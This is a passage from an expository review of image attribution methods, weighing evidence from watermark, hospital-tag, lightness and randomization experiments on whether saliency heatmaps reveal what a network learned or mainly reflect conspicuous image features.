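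SSIM is a poor measure of how much attribution the tag receives. The ideal map is black except at the tag, so a map can resemble it just by being dark elsewhere. A completely black map, which assigns no attribution to anything, would score about 0.9 if the tag covered 5% of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues calibrate the scale with pairs of random images, which score close to zero. A better baseline would be the normal network's map of the same picture without the tag.

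They also compared the two networks' maps on pictures without the tag, which gives stronger evidence. Adding the tag made the maps more alike in eleven of the twelve combinations of method and task, all except guided backpropagation on hand X-rays. For integrated gradients on hand X-rays, it raised the similarity from 0.35 to 0.53. If only the spurious network highlighted the tag, adding it should make the maps less alike, so the simplest explanation is that both networks highlight it.

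Whether this is an error again depends on what the attribution is used for. The spurious score shows that the tag rarely changes the normal network's predicted class, but the tag could still lower the network's confidence, for example from 95% to 80%. Attribution to the tag would then reflect a real effect on the output. It would be a false alarm only if someone concluded from it that the training data contained the tag and that the network learned to use it.

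Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Among participants who knew about the possible spurious signals, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a median of 3. Only participants shown TCAV scores clearly rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favorable. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a way to compare types of explanation at this task. An explanation method could do well on such a test and still raise frequent false alarms, because the maps of two networks can differ measurably even if both highlight the tag.

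### New or merely conspicuous

The results from the normal network show that the tag can be highlighted even when a network has not learned the shortcut, but they do not show why. The tag is new to this network, but it is also a block of sharp-edged letters, so novelty and salience both predict a high score. The tag may also be less new than it seems, because X-rays often carry printed letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

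Comparing the normal network with the spurious one cannot isolate the effect of novelty. The tag is equally conspicuous to both, but the networks differ both in whether the tag is new and in whether it predicts a class. Separating these differences requires a network trained on images where the tag appears but does not predict the class. Clark and colleagues added this balanced condition in 2026.

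Some evidence about salience comes from the earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that every method struggled to show that a network relied on the blurred background. An inconspicuous signal that the network uses can therefore be harder to see on the map than a conspicuous tag that it does not use. But blur removes edges while the tag adds them, so the two differ in more than visibility.

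Zhou and colleagues varied visibility more systematically by changing the strength of each alteration while keeping its type and region fixed. For example, they set the watermark in letters of 7 to 15 pixels. Gradient SHAP gave the watermark's region more attribution as the letters grew, but larger letters also fill more of the region. No other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent increase. This counts against the simple account that attribution just follows visibility. However, all these networks needed the alteration to predict the label, and visibility might matter more when a network doesn't need the mark.

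Adebayo and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the whole picture is unfamiliar to the network. Using small pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST, they compared maps from a network trained on clothing with maps from networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. For the gradient method, the average SSIM was 0.70 for both the digit network and the bird and dog network, and 0.57 for the ImageNet network. But the pixel rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations within 0.003 of zero.

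The maps showed a similar shirt whether or not the network had ever seen one. This suggests that much of a map's visible shape comes from the picture, which fits the salience explanation better than the novelty explanation. But it is weak evidence against novelty, because no part of the picture was more novel than the rest. If unfamiliarity raised every score by the same factor, the map would look the same after the usual rescaling to a fixed maximum.

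The near-zero correlations are also hard to interpret because they may partly reflect disagreement about the sign of a pixel's effect rather than about where the important pixels are. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, whose scores are never negative, both reached a correlation of 0.37 with the digit network. With the ImageNet network, though, their correlations were also near zero.

### Attribution that leaks from other images

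A mark can also receive attribution because of where it is. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built pictures from two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square with diagonal lines in every picture. The digit is on top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

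The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the square almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradient highlighted the square as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues call this *feature leakage*, because the gradient highlights places that are informative in other pictures but not in the one being explained.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea by training new networks on pictures with the digit always on top. The gradient then highlighted the digit and left the square dark. The square is equally conspicuous and familiar in both experiments, so neither salience nor novelty can explain the difference. The experiments differ in whether a digit ever appeared where the square is. When the digit was moved to the bottom, the new networks' accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, so they had learned very little about the bottom block.

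A simplified version of their data shows the mechanism. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is also the class, and all the others are zero. A model can simply add up the first five numbers:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

This is always right, and its slope is 1 for each of the five positions, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues prove that an extremely wide network with one hidden layer also has equally steep slopes at all five positions, and zero slope at the other five, when it separates the classes by the largest possible margin. This holds even though a more flexible network could in principle have a steep slope only at the position that holds the signal. Real networks with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way as the extremely wide one.

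The gradient is correct here, because drawing a digit over the square would probably change the output, just as moving the ball would in the Breakout example. Leakage also doesn't clearly violate the statistical association property. Across the whole dataset, a pixel in either block is associated with the class, because it belongs to the digit half of the time. The mistake is to conclude that the square is informative in this particular picture.

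Shah and colleagues suspect that leakage also explains their results on photographs. They retrained networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when they kept less than 40% of the pixels, the ones with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy. The pattern reversed for networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs, and in the digit experiment such networks highlighted only the digit. These results are consistent with leakage but do not confirm it, because nobody knows which pixels of these photographs are informative.

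Leakage could contribute to false alarms on new marks. Dogs can appear almost anywhere in a photograph, while a hand X-ray usually shows the hand in the middle. A tag near the edge of a dog photograph is therefore more likely to cover a place that matters in other pictures from the same task. Consistent with this, the normal networks' maps resembled the tag-only map most closely for dog breeds, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

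In the simplified model, subtracting the attribution that the same place receives without the mark, as Yang and Kim did for their dog, corrects for leakage with the gradient but not with integrated gradients. Suppose the signal is at position 4 and someone adds a new mark of 0.5 at position 2. The slope at position 2 is 1 before and after, so the difference is zero. But integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives position 2 a score of 0 before and 0.5 after. The subtraction doesn't remove this credit, which the mark gets because the model treats it as weak evidence of the signal that other inputs have there.

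## One image, three training histories: the watermark and lightness experiments

In their 2026 preprint, Clark and colleagues included the balanced condition that the hospital-tag study lacked. They trained one network design on the same photographs with three different watermark histories, then compared the heatmaps for the same test pictures.

Clark and colleagues used 9,600 photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, half of cats and half of dogs. In the *confounded* setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the *balanced* setting, half of each class had it, and in the third setting no picture did. They divided the photographs into training, validation and test sets in five different ways and trained five networks on each division, for 25 networks per setting. They then made two otherwise identical copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, so any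 difference between the copies' heatmaps is due to the watermark.

The watermark is a Q-shaped logo with some text. It covers 12% of the picture and brightens whatever is under it:

x′ = 1 − m(1 − x)

Here x is the original value of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, x′ is its new value, and m is between 0.2 and 0.4 inside the mark. With m = 0.25, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.8 and a light pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.95, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15. Because some difference remains, a network could in principle restore the lost contrast by using the mark as a suppressor.

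In the main experiment, the mark was always at the top center. Clark and colleagues also ran a version in which its position varied between pictures.

They measured the relative importance on the watermark (RIW), which is the mean attribution per watermark pixel divided by the mean over all pixels in the image. They used absolute values, so negative scores count as much as positive ones. An RIW of 1 means that the watermark's pixels receive average attribution. Since the mark covers 12% of the image, an RIW of 2 means that it receives about 24% of all attribution, and a heatmap that highlighted only the mark would have an RIW of about 8.3.

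They tested deconvolution, integrated gradients, gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. For comparison, they computed the RIW of two heatmaps made without a network. One was the output of a Laplace filter, which subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours, so the output is zero in uniform areas and large at edges. The other was the picture itself, with bright pixels counted as important.

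### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for a high score make different predictions about the pictures with the mark:

| Explanation | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks that never saw the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | High RIW | About 1 | About 1 |
| Suppression | High RIW | High RIW | About 1 |
| Novelty | About 1 | About 1 | High RIW |
| Salience | High RIW | High RIW | Equally high RIW |

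Suppression also predicts a high RIW in the confounded setting, because the watermark covers parts of the image there too. If salience alone explained the results, training history would make no difference, and the edge filter or the raw image would give similar values.

In the confounded setting, if the mark is always at the top center, its absence there suggests a cat, so informativeness could raise the score of that area even when the mark is missing. Varying the position removes most of this effect, because no single area then shows that the mark is absent. The results were similar for both versions, so this effect does not seem to matter much.

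### Whether the networks used the mark

Attribution to the mark can reveal a shortcut only if the confounded networks learned one. Clark and colleagues checked this by testing every network on new pictures from all three settings. They report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. The table shows it in percent for the version with varying positions:

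| Training setting | Confounded test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Unmarked test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 91.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| Balanced | 88.0 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| No watermark | 83.6 | 85.0 | 89.7 |

The confounded networks' score dropped from 91.8 to 79.3 when the mark no longer went with dogs, so the networks had relied on it. They did better on unmarked pictures than on balanced ones, which makes sense because a missing mark pushes every picture toward "cat" by a similar amount and so hardly changes their ranking.

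The other two rows help interpret the heatmaps. Networks that never saw the mark in training lost almost five points when half of the test pictures had it. The mark therefore affected their outputs, so some attribution to it describes these networks correctly. The balanced networks lost only one point, so they had learned in training to cope with the mark. The scores cannot show whether they ignore it or subtract its effect.

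### The mark scores high after every training history

The next table gives the mean RIW for the mark at the top center, averaged over cats and dogs. The first number in each cell is for pictures with the mark, and the second is for the same area in the same pictures without it.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 / 1.05 | 1.29 / 1.05 | 1.77 / 1.24 |
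| Integrated gradients | 1.85 / 1.11 | 1.68 / 1.04 | 2.38 / 1.19 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 / 1.11 | 1.67 / 1.04 | 2.32 / 1.18 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 / 1.16 | 1.71 / 1.07 | 2.25 / 1.20 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 / 1.01 | 1.70 / 0.98 | 3.03 / 1.14 |
| Laplace filter | 1.69 / 1.06 | same | same |
| Raw picture | 1.40 / 0.98 | same | same |

Adding the mark raised the RIW for every method and every training history. With integrated gradients on the confounded networks, for example, the mark's share of all attribution rose from about 13% to 22%.

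Clark and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explains, using the R² of a statistical model that predicts each score from that factor alone. The watermark's presence explained from 45% of the variation for deconvolution to 67% for LRP-ε. For the model-free comparisons, it explained 39% for the edge filter and 51% for the raw picture.

Informativeness predicts a large difference between confounded and balanced networks. The difference was in the predicted direction for all five methods, but it explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. Including the unmarked pictures lowers this figure somewhat, but the means are also close, at 1.85 and 1.68 for integrated gradients.

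A balanced network, for which the watermark does not predict the class, would have produced nearly the same heatmap as the confounded network. A researcher who had only the confounded network would not know this and would naturally conclude that the heatmap had exposed a shortcut, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse pictures.

The RIW was also slightly higher for cats than for dogs, even though the watermark was associated with dogs. The Laplace filter showed the same pattern, at 1.79 for cats and 1.58 for dogs, so the difference probably comes from the photographs.

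Clark and colleagues also took the heatmaps for all 1,440 marked test pictures, subtracted their average, and used a singular value decomposition to find the spatial pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation. The mark was visible in this pattern for every method and training history, which they take as confirmation that it is the most salient structure. This is weaker evidence than the RIW, because the pattern shows where heatmaps vary rather than where attribution is high. In the raw pictures, for instance, the mark reduces variation to between 20% and 40% of its original size, so it should be visible as an area where little changes.

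### Suppression and novelty

All five methods attributed less to the mark in balanced networks than in networks trained without it. If suppression were the main reason for attribution to the mark, the opposite should have happened. The gap was largest for LRP-αβ, with an RIW of 1.70 for the balanced networks and 3.03 for those trained without the mark.

Suppression cannot explain why the watermark scores high here, because the highest scores came from the networks that had no opportunity to learn to suppress it. This does not refute the proofs that attribution methods credit suppressors, since those apply only to models that use a feature to cancel noise, and the balanced networks may have mostly ignored the watermark.

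The novelty account correctly predicted which networks would score the mark highest, but not that the others' RIW would also be well above 1. When Clark and colleagues compared balanced networks with those that never saw the mark, training history explained from 10% (LRP-ε) to 33% (deconvolution) of the variation. When they compared balanced networks with confounded ones, it explained 3% to 26%.

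Deconvolution's mean RIW rose by 0.48 from the balanced networks to those that never saw the mark, the smallest response to novelty of any method. Its scores also vary less from picture to picture, so this smaller difference explains more of the variation (33%).

The comparison with the edge filter also suggests that novelty matters. The filter's RIW of 1.69 is almost the same as the balanced networks' values for every method except deconvolution. With the same four methods, the networks that had never seen the mark reached between 2.25 and 3.03. The pictures are identical, so neither their edges nor their brightness can account for the difference between the networks.

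The table cannot show whether novelty raised the score or familiarity lowered it, but the numbers for unmarked pictures offer a small clue. On these pictures, networks that had never seen the mark gave the top center a higher RIW than the balanced networks did, for example 1.24 instead of 1.05 with deconvolution. Since nothing in these pictures is new, networks trained with a mark in that place may have learned to rely less on that area. This would fit the idea of damping, but damping tied to one place can't fully explain the results if they were similar when the mark's position varied.

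### The same picture with inverted numbers

The watermark is bright and sharp-edged, so a high score could be due to its brightness, its edges or both. Clark and colleagues separated the two by repeating the experiment with inverted color encoding, in which 0 stands for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. This changes the network's input values but not the picture they represent or the absolute values of the edge filter's output.

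New networks trained on the inverted numbers classified about as well as the earlier ones. The confounded networks again relied on the mark, with an AUROC of 92.2% on confounded test pictures and 78.2% on balanced ones.

The heatmaps changed considerably. With gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the mark now lowered the RIW in all three settings. With integrated gradients, it lowered the RIW for the confounded and balanced networks and made no visible difference for those trained without it. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the marked area more attribution than the same area without the mark.

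A linear model shows why this happens. Take a pixel with a weight of 0.5, whose value rises from 0.2 to 0.8 when we add the mark. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiplies the weight by the value:

| Encoding | Weight | Value without mark | Score | Value with mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Inverted | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.40 | 0.2 | −0.10 |

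If we flip the sign of the weight and add 0.5 to the intercept, the inverted model makes exactly the same predictions as the original. But the mark quadruples the size of the score in one encoding and cuts it to a quarter in the other. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation and marginal SHAP with a zero reference give the same scores for this model.

The reversal happens because a baseline of zero means black in the standard encoding and white in the inverted one. A pixel's score therefore depends on its distance from black in the first encoding and from white in the second, and a light mark is far from black and close to white. With a black baseline in the inverted encoding, where black is 1, the marked pixel would score −0.5 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.40, the same as before. So, at least for a linear model, the reversal comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

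"Salience" is a slightly misleading name for the cause in these three methods, because their scores depend on how far a pixel's value is from zero. The mark is equally conspicuous to a person in both encodings, but its score rises in one and usually falls in the other. A dark stamp on a light photograph would be just as conspicuous, but it would probably get a low score in the standard encoding.

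The inverted experiment is also the clearest evidence against the usual reading of a heatmap. The confounded networks demonstrably used the mark to recognize dogs, yet three common attribution methods gave its area less importance with the mark present than with it absent. Someone relying on these heatmaps could miss that the networks used the mark.

Deconvolution did not reverse because it does not multiply by the pixel's value. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) started from a random three-layer convolutional network and concluded that deconvolution and guided backpropagation essentially reconstruct part of the input picture, largely regardless of the class. Edges should therefore appear in the heatmap under either encoding.

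The behaviour of LRP-αβ is harder to explain. Clark and colleagues infer that, like deconvolution, it is more sensitive to edges than to raw values. But its formula normally includes the pixel's value as a factor, as LRP-ε's does, and the two variants moved in opposite directions. The most likely cause is LRP-αβ's separate treatment of positive and negative contributions, though nobody has derived the effect for these networks.

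### Brightening and darkening whole pictures

The second experiment changed the lightness of entire photographs instead of adding something to them. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and encoded each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. They then adjusted the lightness values so that they averaged about 0.33 in darkened pictures, 0.5 in normal ones and 0.67 in lightened ones.

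In the confounded setting, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the baseline setting, all pictures had normal lightness.

The confounded networks learned a strong shortcut. Their AUROC was 96.8% on confounded test pictures and 64.3% on balanced ones, a much larger drop than in the watermark experiment. The balanced networks stayed at about 89% on every test set.

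This experiment measures the relative importance on lightness (RIL), which is the attribution to lightness divided by the average attribution to hue, lightness and saturation. RIL is 1 if lightness gets an average share of the attribution and 3 if it gets all of it.

Darkening and lightening play symmetric roles in this design. In the confounded setting, darkness indicates an animal as reliably as lightness indicates a vehicle. Dark and light pictures are equally common in the balanced setting and equally new in the baseline setting. Informativeness, suppression and novelty therefore all predict that darkening and lightening will change the RIL in the same direction. The adjustment also gives dark and light pictures the same spread of lightness values, so a method that responds only to contrast should not distinguish them much.

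With four of the five methods, the RIL was higher for lightened pictures than for normal ones and lower for darkened pictures, whatever the training history. We would expect this if these methods multiply by the input. Suppose that hue, lightness and saturation contribute equally to the scores of a normal picture, so that the RIL is 1. If the average lightness rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the weights stay the same, the contribution of lightness grows by a third and the RIL becomes 1.2. If the average falls to 0.33, the RIL becomes 0.75.

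Deconvolution was the exception. It showed no noticeable difference between dark, normal and light pictures for the balanced and baseline networks. For the confounded networks, both dark and light pictures had a slightly higher RIL than normal ones, as informativeness predicts. This is the only result in the two experiments that matches the usual reading of a heatmap well. It also fits poorly with the idea that deconvolution only reconstructs the picture, since the pictures were the same for all networks.

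LRP-αβ was also somewhat sensitive to training. The gap between dark and light pictures was wider for the confounded networks than for the others.

### How far salience explains the results

Clark and colleagues first conclude that their results rule out informativeness, suppression and novelty as explanations, which leaves salience or some property they did not control. Later in the same discussion, they say they cannot completely dismiss informativeness and novelty, because the training history did affect the scores.

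The second statement fits the numbers better. Salience explains why the mark scores high after every training history, but not why its RIW with LRP-αβ was 3.03 for one group of networks and 1.70 for another. No single kind of salience explains all the results either, since integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and LRP-ε mostly follow pixel values, while deconvolution seems to follow edges.

If the main conclusion holds more widely, it changes how to interpret many earlier successes. Clark and colleagues mention brain lesions and cancer cells, which often stand out from the surrounding tissue, and objects in Atari games, which contrast with a uniform background. A method that highlighted whatever is bright or sharp-edged would seem to work well in all these cases. Methods may also score well on benchmarks with artificial lesions because the correct answer is the most conspicuous thing in the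 picture. Clark and colleagues recommend new benchmarks in which the informative feature blends into its surroundings.

Many methods may do badly on them. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues found that popular methods often could not clearly beat random scores, let alone edge filters.

### Heatmaps of networks that know nothing

Researchers have suspected since at least 2018 that heatmaps mainly redraw the input image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produces images strikingly similar to some heatmaps. They proposed testing attribution methods by destroying what a network has learned.

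In their *model randomization test*, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, working back from the last layer to the first, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In their *data randomization test*, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heatmap stays the same in these tests, it cannot depend on what the network learned about the classes.

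Gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Randomizing the weights barely changed the output of guided backpropagation, which most resembled the edge detector. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost at once.

Adebayo and colleagues explain that the picture remains visible because integrated gradients and LRP-ε approximate the product of the input and the gradient. If the gradient is random, this product is a noisy version of the input, in which black areas stay black. The same multiplication later caused the reversal in the inverted encoding.

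The other reason is convolution, and it applies even to the plain gradient. In a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter responses around it are positive. In a uniform area, usually all nine are positive or none are, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Near an edge, some are positive and others are not, so the gradient changes. The heatmap therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

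### Signs, black pixels and the choice of task

An earlier version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), claimed that random and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar heatmaps. In a reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that for integrated gradients the similarity was due to two choices in the analysis.

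One was taking absolute values, which treats a pixel that supports a class the same as one that opposes it. The other was a black baseline. About 80% of the pixels in the handwritten digits were black, and integrated gradients gives these pixels a score of zero for any network. They therefore tie for last place in both heatmaps, which inflates the rank correlation between the heatmaps. Even if the scores of the other 20% were random, the correlation would be about 0.98.

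When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the heatmap values, the correlation between the heatmaps of the trained and the randomized network fell to zero. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4. They got about the same correlation, 0.42, by multiplying the picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The remaining similarity therefore comes from the picture, whose brightness is a factor in both heatmaps.

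They claimed only that the randomization results had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, not that the method was trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* responded to their concerns by reporting correlations both with and without signs.

The objection also applies to the 2026 experiments, which use absolute values and, in the standard encoding, a black baseline. If the watermark supports "dog" in a confounded network but has small positive and negative effects in a balanced one, signed scores might distinguish the two networks where the RIW does not. But many people look at heatmaps that show only the size of the scores, and the RIW fairly measures what they would see.

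Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good heatmap for a trained network will highlight the digit. A random network also responds to the digit because the picture contains nothing else. The two heatmaps can then be similar even if the method describes each network correctly.

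They therefore designed tasks in which the two should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digit pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the class. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained networks and both objects for the random one.

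These examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but Yona and Greenfeld did not measure how often it does. Yang and Kim measured attribution to a pasted dog and found that guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges whether or not the network needed the dog. A watermarked photograph also contains two competing objects, the animal and the mark. Clark and colleagues found that the heatmaps highlighted the mark for every kind of network, although they did not test guided backpropagation.

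### What should survive randomization

A more fundamental objection is that the heatmaps should be somewhat similar. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. A correct heatmap must therefore leave the lake dark both before and after randomization.

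They demonstrated this by randomizing the upper layers of a trained network and then applying layer-wise relevance propagation. The lake, skin and grass stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers stayed visible. In networks with skip connections, which copy values past a layer, randomizing one layer can even leave the outputs largely unchanged.

Binder and colleagues also show that the test favors noisy methods. Many researchers compare the heatmaps using SSIM, and a method that returned random noise would do extremely well because two noise patterns are never similar. This may partly explain why plain gradients, which are often noisy, pass so easily. Five of the six researchers behind the horse-tag study, including Binder, also worked on this paper, so they are defending a method they helped to develop, though this does not affect the mathematics.

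Researchers still use the test, but more carefully. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. The result can also depend on the choice of measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of a network barely changed the pixel rankings in SplitLRP heatmaps (correlation about 1.00), but the heatmaps' SSIM fell to around 0.5.

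*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar disagreement in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. After full randomization, one method's heatmaps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped barely more than expected by chance. Integrated gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. The resemblance between heatmaps of trained and random networks may therefore depend on the architecture as well as the method.

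The argument by Binder and colleagues also applies to the 2026 experiments, where heatmaps resemble the output of edge filters. A convolutional network needs edges to recognize a cat, so a correct heatmap for it should look somewhat like that output. The resemblance alone does not show that a heatmap ignores the network.

The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is harder to answer in this way. Both kinds of network have to recognize cats and dogs, so their heatmaps should agree about the animal. But they use the mark differently, as the confounded networks' drop in AUROC from 91.8% to 79.3% shows. A method that explains what a network has learned should show this difference on the mark. Integrated gradients gave an RIW of 1.85 against 1.68.

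## What the watermark experiment leaves mixed, and a design that would separate the explanations

The watermark experiment is less conclusive about suppression and novelty than about informativeness, because neither the balanced nor the absent condition isolates a single cause.

### What the three training settings mix together

Clark and colleagues describe the balanced mark as a possible suppressor, but they did not test whether any network used it as one, and the AUROC scores cannot settle this.

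Subtracting the watermark would also have helped the networks little. Every marked picture had the same strokes at the same opacity, and the fur between the strokes remained visible. When the mark lay entirely on an uninformative background, there was nothing to restore. Clark and colleagues did not separately analyze the pictures in which the mark covered the animal, so the low RIW of the balanced networks may come largely from cases without any suppression.

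Where the watermark covers the animal, the RIW is ambiguous. It counts all attribution to the covered pixels, which still show some of the animal, so a high score could reflect attribution to the watermark or to what is underneath it, for example an ear.

The networks in the absent condition had never seen the mark, so they had also had no training in ignoring it, and this condition can't separate the two effects. The confounded networks' results suggest that learned ignoring isn't the whole explanation. Training had no reason to make these networks ignore a useful mark, so if it were, they should have scored higher. Their RIW for integrated gradients was 1.85, much closer to the balanced networks' 1.68 than to the absent condition's 2.38. However, a confounded network only has to detect whether the mark is there, so training could damp most of its response to the mark's 1,983 pixels and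 keep just enough to detect it.

All the networks were small and convolutional. Clark and colleagues explain that they wanted to compare attribution methods rather than architectures, and that their design resembles those of earlier studies, including the study of the horse pictures. But the neural network in that study did not highlight the tag, which is already some reason to think the result depends on the model.

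They took absolute values to get a general measure of importance that did not favor either class, but this hides the direction of the mark's influence. Suppose 100 mark pixels each score +0.02 in one network, while in another network half score +0.02 and half score −0.02. The mark raises the first network's output by 2 and has no net effect on the second's, but both networks have the same RIW.

Integrated gradients heatmaps must contain the missing information. The marked and unmarked copies share a baseline, so by completeness the difference between their total scores equals the mark's effect on the output. But that difference may be spread over the whole picture. If we instead use the unmarked copy as the baseline, all of the effect is attributed to the mark, because every other pixel equals its baseline value.

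The RIW also compares the mark with the average pixel rather than with the animal. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the cats and dogs may have received at least as much attribution as the mark. They left the rest of each photograph uncontrolled because nobody fully knows what is informative in real pictures.

### The interaction between training and the mark

If novelty matters, adding the mark should raise the RIW more in networks trained without it than in networks trained with it. This is an *interaction*, because the mark's effect depends on the network's training. Salience alone would produce the same rise in all networks.

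Clark and colleagues fitted one statistical model with the watermark's presence as the only factor and another with only the training setting. They justify this by noting that the two factors are orthogonal, since every test picture appears with and without the mark under every setting. This keeps the two effects from being confused, but neither model includes the interaction between the factors.

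We can calculate the interaction from the mean RIW values they report. For integrated gradients on cat pictures, adding the mark has these effects:

confounded: 1.89 − 1.11 = 0.78
balanced: 1.72 − 1.03 = 0.69
absent: 2.44 − 1.17 = 1.27

The balanced networks are the natural reference because the mark was familiar to them and uninformative. Compared with them, informativeness adds 0.78 − 0.69 = 0.09 and novelty adds 1.27 − 0.69 = 0.58. The other methods have the same pattern:

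| Method, cat pictures | Rise, confounded | Rise, balanced | Rise, absent | Added by informativeness | Added by novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.27 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| LRP-ε | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.13 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.10 | 0.79 | 2.05 | 0.31 | 1.26 |

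On dog pictures, novelty again adds more than informativeness for every method. "Novelty" here still includes the lack of training in ignoring the mark.

The figure of 0.09 somewhat understates the effect of informativeness, because the mark's absence is also informative to the confounded networks. Their RIW for unmarked pictures was 1.11, against 1.03 for the balanced networks. Among the marked pictures alone, informativeness adds 0.17 to RIW and novelty adds 0.72.

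Interactions can disappear on a different scale, and the RIW is a ratio, so it makes sense to compare ratios as well. The mark multiplied the RIW by 1.70 in the confounded networks, 1.67 in the balanced ones and 2.09 in those that had never seen it. On this scale informativeness adds almost nothing, while the novelty effect is still clear.

From these numbers, the training setting appears more important than it does from the published R² values. Clark and colleagues report that the difference between balanced and absent training explains 13% of the variation for integrated gradients. But half of the pictures in that analysis had no mark and therefore contained nothing new. In a rough calculation from the published standard errors for the marked cat pictures alone, the same difference explains about 59% of the variation. The difference between confounded and balanced training explains about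 11%, compared with a published figure of 2%.

Salience still has a large role. More than half of the rise in the absent networks (0.69 of 1.27) also occurred in the balanced networks, where the mark was neither new nor informative.

We should also be less certain about all of these differences than the published p-values imply. Although Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks per setting, their statistical analysis used one division of the data and averaged each picture's score over five networks. The standard errors therefore measure how much the scores vary between pictures. They do not measure how much the scores would differ with another five networks, which is more relevant because training acts on the network.

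### Testing for association and use separately

To find out a feature's role, we need to know whether it is associated with the target and whether the model uses it. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined tests of both in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. They wrote about brain recordings, but the tests apply to other data too.

The association test looks at one feature at a time and asks whether it varies with the target. The use test asks whether the best possible prediction gets worse when we remove the feature and keep all the others. Together they give four classes:

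| | Removing it makes prediction worse | Removing it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the target | Informative, and adds something the other features lack | Informative but redundant |
| Not associated with the target | Suppressor | Irrelevant |

In the diabetes example, the glucose reading is informative and necessary, and a less exact copy of it would be redundant. The breakfast carbohydrate is a suppressor, and the patient's shoe size is presumably irrelevant. The association test can distinguish the carbohydrate from the glucose reading, which a drop in performance after removal cannot do by itself.

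Weichwald and colleagues describe suppressors as features that "provide brain state context". They note that Todd and colleagues had called these features confounds, even though the features are not associated with the target. They also point out that if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, a linear model's weights show which features it needs, and its activation pattern shows which features are associated with the target.

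They tried the tests on recordings from 17 men who were told either to rest or to plan an arm movement. The features were the strengths of a brain rhythm at six sources. All six varied with the instruction, so none was a suppressor. When they shuffled one source at a time and measured how well a random forest could still recover the instruction, only two sources were necessary, one in a movement area and one in a visual area. They concluded that the instruction affected the other four only indirectly.

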